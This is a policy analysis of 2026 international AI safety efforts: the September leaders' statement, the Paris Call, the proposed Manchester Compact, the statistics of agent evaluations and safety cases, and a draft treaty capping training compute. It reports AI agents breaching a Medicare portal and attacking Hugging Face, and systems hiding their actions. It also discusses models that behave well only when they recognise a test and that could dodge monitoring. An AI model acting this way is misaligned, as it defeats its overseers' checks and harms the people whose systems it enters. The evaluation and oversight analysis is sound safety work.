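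The statement's signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Some accounts speak of 22 countries because the statement has 22 names, but two of those are Finland's president and prime minister. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays reporting by Politico, neither did Italy and Poland.

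The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

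The firmest request is to companies, which is odd because a company can promise to test its models, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. The leaders who signed could have undertaken to propose such laws at home, but did not. They asked for an institution without specifying thresholds, powers or a date. They also did not explicitly ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out.

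The timing was awkward for one of these governments, Australia. Finland published the statement, which asked for shared reporting of incidents, two days after Anthony Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before he told the public.

Stubb told Politico that he preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But he wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea merely because the body would be under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take up the subject. Both men seem to have been looking for an arrangement that Washington could accept, since Trump rejects international regulation of AI.

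*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines what such an agency could inspect. Frontier models depend on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure and a steady supply of advanced chips, and inspectors can find and count both. The paper assumes that progress will still come mainly from more computing power. If developers learn to get similar results with much less, an agency that counts chips will miss them. It would also have missed the incidents of 2026, which came from a known company's models in places an inspector could easily have found. To detect a stray agent, the agency would need access to the company's logs, and the September signatories did not say whether "verification" would include that access.

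The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the statement but found it inadequate. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked each country to require licences for AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. Countries could do all of this without a treaty, so Aguirre's complaint is partly that leaders were asking the UN for what they could have done themselves. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He also warned governments against shielding companies from liability in exchange for cooperation.

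### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants in Paris and by video, including government leaders, heads of AI companies and researchers. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call is separate from the September statement and has a different sponsor and different terms, but both deal with testing, incidents and loss of control, and five of the six countries that first signed the Call had also signed in September. The main change is that companies also signed the Call and made their own commitments.

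Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the first signatories, as announced by the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Among these were both the operator of the agents in the July attack and the company they attacked. Four non-profit organisations signed as well.

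ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, drawing on the French presidency's communiqué. The table lists each group's commitments separately.

| Who | What they undertook |
|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | To publish what is known of their systems' abilities, limits and risks; to help qualified outside experts evaluate them; to set up means of interrupting their operation; to strengthen internal oversight |
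| Governments | To clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders; to open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Signatories together | To agree a common framework for evaluation, covering loss of control as well as misuse; to put non-sensitive results in a public repository; to improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents |

Most of these commitments concern testing and disclosure. The one most directly about behavior concerns interrupting a system, and accounts of it differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the firms committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, while ABC Color reports that they committed to having the means to do so. The difference matters because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any point in July, but no alert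 led anyone to do it.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor any sanctions in the French communiqué. The commitment to report incidents also has no published deadline, so OpenAI could have taken 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach without clearly breaking the commitment. The promise to let outsiders evaluate models is more useful, because the evaluators could say publicly if a signatory refused.

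NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces a post Macron wrote afterwards, in which he said he had secured commitments "from everyone". Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their governments was among the first to sign. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, favoured technical exchanges on risk and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain wanted to raise the subject during its 2027 G20 presidency and has its own text, the Manchester Compact. BetaKit noted that China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

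By the Bridgetown summit, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies as signatories, according to dpa-AFX. That was three times as many governments as at the start, but only one more company.

### The United Nations and China's alternative

The UN has two standing bodies on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel may not cover military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs produce a non-binding summary.

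The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. Aguirre writes that on the day of the September statement, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the Hugging Face attack. A panel like this can narrow disputes about facts, but it can't make a company hand over the records that would settle them.

In one of his last appearances as UN secretary-general, António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He was speaking at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted later in November. The Brussels Times reported that he wanted governments to establish the framework by the following year, with independent and credible oversight. He told reporters that governments were too often "playing catch-up", and that developers themselves had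 not always anticipated how their systems behaved.

The outcome at Bridgetown was a request to start talks. If member states agree, they will still have to decide whether the framework is binding, which systems it covers and who provides oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the proposal. The speakers disagreed about pace. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the companies' power. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but also needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

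In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are to coordinate rules and help developing countries obtain and use AI. The published proposal did not mention inspectors or a power to stop a dangerous model. China had already called for AI to always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but the new proposal puts more weight on access, which many poorer governments probably see as the more urgent problem.

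A Chinese-led organisation could bring in countries that the Western summits were slow to include. It could also let governments choose the forum with the weakest requirements. A country that disliked the testing rules in a UN framework could point to its membership in the Shanghai organisation as proof that it took the subject seriously.

### Why more signatures tend to mean weaker terms

The table compares the main texts that governments signed outside the treaty system, with the numbers at their launch.

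| Text | Governments | United States | China | What the signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Concern and joint research |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Concern, and work on risk thresholds |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed | General principles |
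| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries | Signed | Signed | General aims and voluntary projects |
| September statement, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Requests that companies test and governments share reports |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing, disclosure and means of shutdown |

The Bletchley and New Delhi statements are the only ones that both the United States and China signed, and governments did not promise to test anything in either. The Paris Call has the most specific commitments and began with the fewest governments. Six texts are a small sample, and more signatories don't always mean a weaker text, since Seoul had almost as many as Bletchley and described the danger better.

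This is partly due to how diplomats draft. When everyone has to agree, any government can have a clause removed by refusing to sign, so the text includes only what the least willing government will accept. As more governments join, they also add the subjects they worry about, such as jobs, energy or access to computers, and by the Paris summit in 2025 these had displaced loss of control.

Some governments also give up much more than others by signing. Iceland and Moldova give up almost nothing by calling for mandatory tests of frontier models, because nobody builds such models there. The same call would affect some of the largest companies in the United States, and it would affect China's race to catch up. The September signatories could use firm language partly because most of the companies they were addressing were in other countries. Such a statement can put pressure on Washington and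 Beijing, but it can't replace their consent.

### Whether shared language leads to rules

Defenders of the summits reply that governments can't write binding rules about a danger until they agree to name it. Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian law professor quoted by CJME, counted the Bletchley statement among that summit's successes. The scientific assessment by Bengio and colleagues also grew out of that meeting. Some of the summits' ideas later appeared in law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. Legislators might have done this without the summits, but the summits had already supplied the terms.

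Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a related case for many overlapping efforts instead of one central authority, because several bodies can work on different problems at once and improve their methods as the technology changes. Singapore's leaders expressed a similar view when they signed in September. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wanted to "build common ground and bring more countries along", and his digital minister, Josephine Teo, added that practical work had to back up cooperation.

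The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed that the ozone layer needed protection but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later they added binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. In between, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the American chemical industry came to support international limits. Governments also knew which substances to cut. The attack on Hugging Face was a similarly alarming discovery about AI, but governments have no equally clear remedy, because nobody knows how to guarantee that AI systems behave as intended. They could still require testing, logs and rapid warnings without such a guarantee.

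Governments have made less progress on thresholds. Ministers in Seoul said they would work out when a model's risks become severe. The leaders in Paris left the subject out, and the September signatories, who returned to it more than two years after Seoul, gave no figure or definition.

In his video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This would give American companies a commercial reason to accept the principles even if their own government never signed. Each participating country would need a law to impose the condition, and the US government might well treat it as a barrier to trade. Agreeing to principles is also easy. Aguirre's version, in which countries exclude companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements, would demand much more, because regulators would first have to write requirements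 that a company could fail.

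## The United Kingdom's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called on other governments to agree on four guardrails for AI, which he wants to combine in a "Manchester Compact". He hopes G20 leaders will sign it when Britain hosts their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain had not signed the September statement and was not among the first governments to sign the Paris Call. The compact comes closer than either text to promising that AI systems behave as intended.

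### The four guardrails

Burnham presented the plan to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. The table paraphrases the wording that 10 Downing Street published the same day.

| Guardrail | Kind of promise |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | A result, and the means to correct a failure |
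| Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents | Disclosure and notification |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Outside testing |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | A general aim |

Only the first guardrail describes how AI systems themselves must behave. None of the four would stop a company from training a model of any size. The phrase "quick to report incidents" sets no deadline, and the Paris Call has the same gap. Burnham has not said how governments would find out that one of them had broken the compact, or what would happen then.

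There are already two readings of the demand that people can tell when AI is going wrong. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported it as users being able to tell the AI that it has gone wrong, which a feedback button would satisfy. Downing Street's wording requires much more, because somebody has to be watching the AI. No one was effectively watching during the attack on Hugging Face.

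Burnham also told the committee that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced services offline the week before, was "enabled using AI tools". Investigators had not established who was responsible. If a person directed the tools, the tools did what that person wanted, so the attack falls under the guardrail about bad actors, not the first guardrail.

### The route to the summit

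Burnham first raised the idea in September, on the eve of his speech to the UN General Assembly. He said Britain's ties with the European Union, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He did not want to sound like a "doom-monger" then, and planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. By late November he was warning of a "tipping point".

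The G20 includes the United States, China and most other countries with frontier developers, but its leaders' declarations are political commitments and normally need every member's consent. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with the position of Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a priority and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The other members could go ahead without him. They adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite a US boycott, although Argentina declined to endorse it. A compact adopted that way would not include the US government, which has the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

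Downing Street said AISI would publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in mid-December. As of 4 December, AISI was not known to have published them, so other governments will have little time to study them before the meeting.

Britain already has one partner for this work, Canada. Under an agreement renewed in October (published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*), the two countries will develop compatible security standards, compare evaluation methods and explore running coordinated tests. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries, which is useful because few governments have a testing body of its size. The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

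Burnham accepts that waiting for the Manchester summit would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. AISI's measurements support him. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If that length doubles every five months, it will grow about fivefold in the year before the summit, and negotiators who studied today's models would be setting terms for considerably more capable ones.

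### AISI's letter

Burnham drew much of his warning from a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up. They wrote that how far the process would go was "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build more capable AI with no people involved.

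The directors concluded that, if nothing changes, AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it, and that the harm could be serious. They wrote that they believe this but "remain highly uncertain". Burnham's phrase "tipping point" sounds more definite than the passage he read to MPs, which gave neither a probability nor a date.

They were firmer about the tools for keeping AI under control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This does not show that the techniques will fail, and a developer could fairly answer that nobody can test a method on models that do not exist yet. The practical effect of the missing evidence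 depends on who has the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a model is dangerous before they can act, the developer can carry on without it. If the developer must first show that its model is safe, then on AISI's account no developer could currently do so for a much more capable model.

According to UA.News, the directors also warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without people may appear only after the process has begun. Governments could therefore act late under a compact that called for action when they saw those signs.

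Researchers disagree about how much AI has already sped up its own development. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, discusses a METR study of Anthropic. METR found that as of October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster, which could explain much of the gain. The blogger agrees that people must stay in real control of AI development, but thinks it is a mistake to treat every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since the field has long worked that way. The first guardrail seems compatible with this view, because it would let a company hand most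 of its research to AI systems as long as people could still follow the work and stop it.

### Terms abroad before a law at home

Britain has no law that requires developers of frontier models to test them, report their failures or let inspectors in, and Burnham did not announce one on 30 November. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it would not fill this gap because it is aimed at the services that attackers might hit. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* points out that Burnham's party, Labour, committed in its 2024 manifesto to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie concedes that the case for this was largely hypothetical in 2024, but thinks that Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown security flaws, has since made it real.

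The most detailed objection in Parliament comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee with a Labour chair. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Eight of them closely match things that Burnham now wants the G20 to agree to.

| What Burnham asks of the G20 | Where the committee finds gaps in Britain |
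|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can step in | A power to stop a system; controls on training and on internal use, with containment that someone can enforce |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Safety evidence before release; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check | A legal right of access to models; independent verification of safety claims |
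| AI stays out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights |

The other two gaps concern what risk is acceptable and who is liable when something goes wrong. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had said in October that Britain could not allow companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). His committee had just heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. In a separate letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers after the Hugging Face attack whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

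AISI can only ask to test new models because it has no right of access, and this is already a practical problem. In late September the press reported that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report on the refusal, and the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell. Stuart Harvey, who runs the British software company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of doing business in the country.

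There is a case for the government's order of work. Most frontier developers are American, and if Britain legislated alone, they might delay releasing their models there or share less with AISI. The institute's influence has rested on companies' goodwill, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. An agreement among the largest economies would also leave companies fewer places to go to avoid regulation.

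A G20 declaration binds no company, so Britain will need a domestic law even if the summit succeeds. It could pass one now without other countries' consent, and the law would immediately apply to at least one leading developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain would also have a working text to show other governments. A short act on access and incident reporting would probably strengthen Britain's position more than it would annoy the companies, because Burnham is asking other countries to accept duties that Britain has not itself imposed. Some want him to go much further. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that the country must prepare for the possibility that developers cannot reliably control their own systems.

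### How an evaluation works

Suppose the G20 adopts the compact and an inspector has to check the first guardrail. She wants to know whether a research agent will respect a website's refusal, which the agent at the Medicare portal failed to do. Her evaluation would go roughly as follows.

1. She defines a failure. Here it is any attempt to get data that the website has refused to provide.
2. She builds a copy of a statistics website on a closed network, so that a failure harms nobody.
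3. She writes tasks like those that real users set, including some where the lawful route leads nowhere.
4. She runs each task many times, because a model given the same task twice may act differently.
5. She reads the logs and marks each run as clean or failed.
6. She works out what the count implies about the agent's conduct in ordinary use.

Each step involves choices that can change the result. If her tasks are too easy, the agent never has a reason to misbehave. The instructions and software around the model also matter, as OpenAI's tests after the July attack showed. A pass therefore applies only to the model in the setting she tested.

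Developers have similar trouble with their own models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as grown more than designed, and the company says it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

### How many clean runs a promise needs

Assume for now that the test is realistic and that no run affects another. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector sees n clean runs and asks how high p could be without making that result surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so she solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians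 call this the rule of three.

At 95 per cent confidence, n runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a promise that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure weakens the result considerably, as the last column shows.

| Runs | Failure rate supported if every run is clean | If one run fails |
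|---|---|---|
| 122 | Below 1 in 41 | Below 1 in 26 |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 63 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 630 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 6,300 |

The first row matches the size of a real test. In July 2026 AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, AISI could have claimed only that the rate was below about 2.5 per cent. Evaluators often choose tasks that tempt a model to misbehave, so 8 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use, but it is far above 1 in 10,000. Eastern Eye reports that in AISI's recent tests AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without being told to.

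A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 uses is not especially strict. If people used an agent a million times a day, it could still fail up to 100 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures do, but in a simple count, a failure that reads a file list counts the same as one that shuts down a hospital.

A large company could manage 30,000 runs. If each took two hours and 100 ran at once, they would finish in 25 days. Reading the logs is harder, because at ten minutes each it would take one person about three years. Evaluators would therefore have to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which make mistakes. If the readers miss half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 5,000.

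Developers can also pass by luck if they adjust the model after each failure and test again. If 20 successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one completes a test series without a failure is about 64 per cent. A sound standard would require the company to report every series it ran, including the ones that failed.

The assumption that runs do not affect each other fails for agents that can communicate, as OpenAI's did in July. Thirty thousand tests of agents working alone would have revealed little about the danger of agents communicating.

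### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, and models increasingly tell the two apart. If a model passes a test that it recognised as a test, the result is evidence only of how it behaves when it recognises one.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it spots a test, and it spots nine tests in ten. Of 30,000 clean runs, 27,000 then give the inspector no evidence about its conduct elsewhere. The other 3,000 support a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times weaker than the one she thought she had established. If the model spots every test, she has learned nothing about ordinary use. She usually doesn't know what proportion of tests the model spots, so she can't correct for it. This can happen without the model plotting anything, because developers train models partly on tasks that look like tests, and a model may learn to be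 more careful in such situations.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real users' tasks. They can also keep checking a model's logs after release, when people are using it for real tasks, but by then it can cause harm. A treaty that limits computing power avoids the difficulty, because inspectors can count chips without knowing how a model behaves.

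The other half of the first guardrail, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, is easier to check. The inspector can hold a drill. She has an agent follow a script that breaks the rules in a harmless copy of a real system, without telling the staff on duty, and measures how long they take to notice and stop it. If they catch all of 60 attempts, she can claim by the same arithmetic that they miss fewer than 1 in 20. The result depends much less on the model's good behaviour, because she has scripted the bad behaviour. Drills can't show that staff would catch a method nobody has thought of, but OpenAI would very likely have failed a drill in early July. A compact could require drills long before anyone knows how to guarantee that a model does what its developers intend.

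### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has already applied something like the first guardrail to itself. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Evidently a developer can test whether a model stays within what the user has authorised, which is half of the definition of intended behaviour used here, and will sometimes shelve a release because of the result.

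But OpenAI chose the test and the pass mark, judged the result and could reverse the decision at any time. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper. A competitor with a similar model and a lower pass mark could release it without breaking any rule. Holding back a public release also does not stop a company from running the model internally, and OpenAI was running its agents internally when they entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic voluntarily went a step further on the day of Burnham's announcement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, Associated Press reported.

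### Safety cases

A pass mark on a single test cannot establish everything the agreement promises. The developer could instead write a safety case. AISI describes safety cases as "structured arguments for the safety of a system" in a specified environment, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of its research agenda. The developer states a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 killed 167 people.

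A safety case for the research agent might claim that it will not enter a computer without permission more than once in 20,000 runs. To show this by testing alone, the developer would need about 60,000 clean runs. It could instead claim that the agent attempts an intrusion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, which takes 3,000 clean runs to support, and that monitoring stops all but 1 in 20 attempts, which takes 60 successful drills. Multiplied together, the two limits give 1 in 20,000. This approach needs 3,060 tests instead of 60,000, but it gives less confidence because either claim could be wrong. It also lets the inspector know exactly which claims she needs to attack.

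She would probably challenge the multiplication, which is valid only if the agent's own attempts are no harder to catch than the ones in the drills. A capable model might detect the monitoring and make attempts only when it was unlikely to be caught. Its attempts would then be rare and nearly all successful, and the real rate of intrusions could be close to 1 in 1,000. The case also covers only the environment it describes. If someone steals the weights, the developer's monitoring no longer covers the model, and that part of the argument no longer holds.

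An older weakness of safety cases is that the author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. AI developers have no comparable record, but they have strong commercial reasons to believe that their models are ready.

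Protecting against this requires a reviewer whom the developer did not choose, who understands the technology and can see the evidence behind each claim. AISI would be the natural choice for frontier models in Britain. It would need access to the logs, the failed test series and the model itself, but developers are currently free to refuse all of these.

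## A draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI

If no developer can show that a much more capable model will behave as intended, governments could promise each other that nobody will build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest detailed version of this promise. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would stop AI development well short of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, and would keep everyone else from building it. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

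### Why the draft limits chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Testing a finished model has the weaknesses described earlier and may also come too late. Barnett (2026), one of the drafters, explains in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A government that deleted a dangerous model also could not prove to a rival that no copies remained.

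The draft therefore limits training compute, which inspectors can check by counting chips, although compute is only a rough guide to danger.

### What the parties would promise

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. Other states could join the treaty, and the council could admit more members. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for thirty days. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before someone elsewhere did. They do not think the parallel restraint that Sheehan favours would be enough.

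Article I bans artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a version under which no party may develop or deploy it "by any means". Article II defines ASI as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft treats unauthorised training beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build ASI. The limit for clusters is measured in H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia.

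| What the draft limits | Figure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model, lower limit | 10²² FLOP | Above this, American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| Training a new model, upper limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| Chips in one cluster | The equivalent of 16 H100s | The owner must place any larger cluster in a declared, monitored facility |

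The upper limit is below the training compute developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the limit by then. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because later models get more ability out of the same compute. The technical body could allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

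Article V would give each country 120 days to find its larger clusters and submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips. Each country would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A small company with three eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. It could keep its chips but would probably have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

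Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production they could not track would have to stop. Article VII would let them install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner described them truthfully. If they still could not tell whether a cluster was being used for forbidden work, the owner would have to switch it off.

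Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across distant sites, or produce better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here, because better methods would undermine a limit on compute. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that it would be possible to interview them and notice when some change jobs. As an American precedent, they cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it.

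If someone reports a hidden site, Article X gives the host country 24 hours to let inspectors in, up to 20 times a year. The council must first agree by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious flaw. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Their draft does let both countries run their own intelligence efforts and see everything the technical body collects. The United States might learn this way that something was wrong at a Chinese site, but it still could not force an inspection.

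### States that stay out or leave

Parties could not normally sell AI chips or the machines for making them to a state that did not join. If that state tried to build ASI, parties could impose sanctions and visa bans. Article XII would let any party, as a last resort, sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The council would review the action, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

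The state under attack would have made no such promise, since a treaty does not bind countries outside it. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Many international lawyers would call such a strike illegal. Scher and colleagues point to Israel's and America's air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that states do this anyway. They wrote the threat into the treaty because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. If the target state had nuclear weapons, attacking it could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

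A party could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might comply under pressure, but it's hard to imagine the United States or China doing so.

### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. An H100 has a top speed of about 1,980 trillion operations per second in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI training. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half their top speed in practice, so sixteen H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

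The longer run would take four years in FP16, a more precise format in which the H100 runs at half the speed. The draft counts low-precision operations in full, so the two-year figure is the relevant one.

Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table uses the same assumptions. Its power figures and signs of activity are taken or derived from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of eight proposals for controlling AI hardware.

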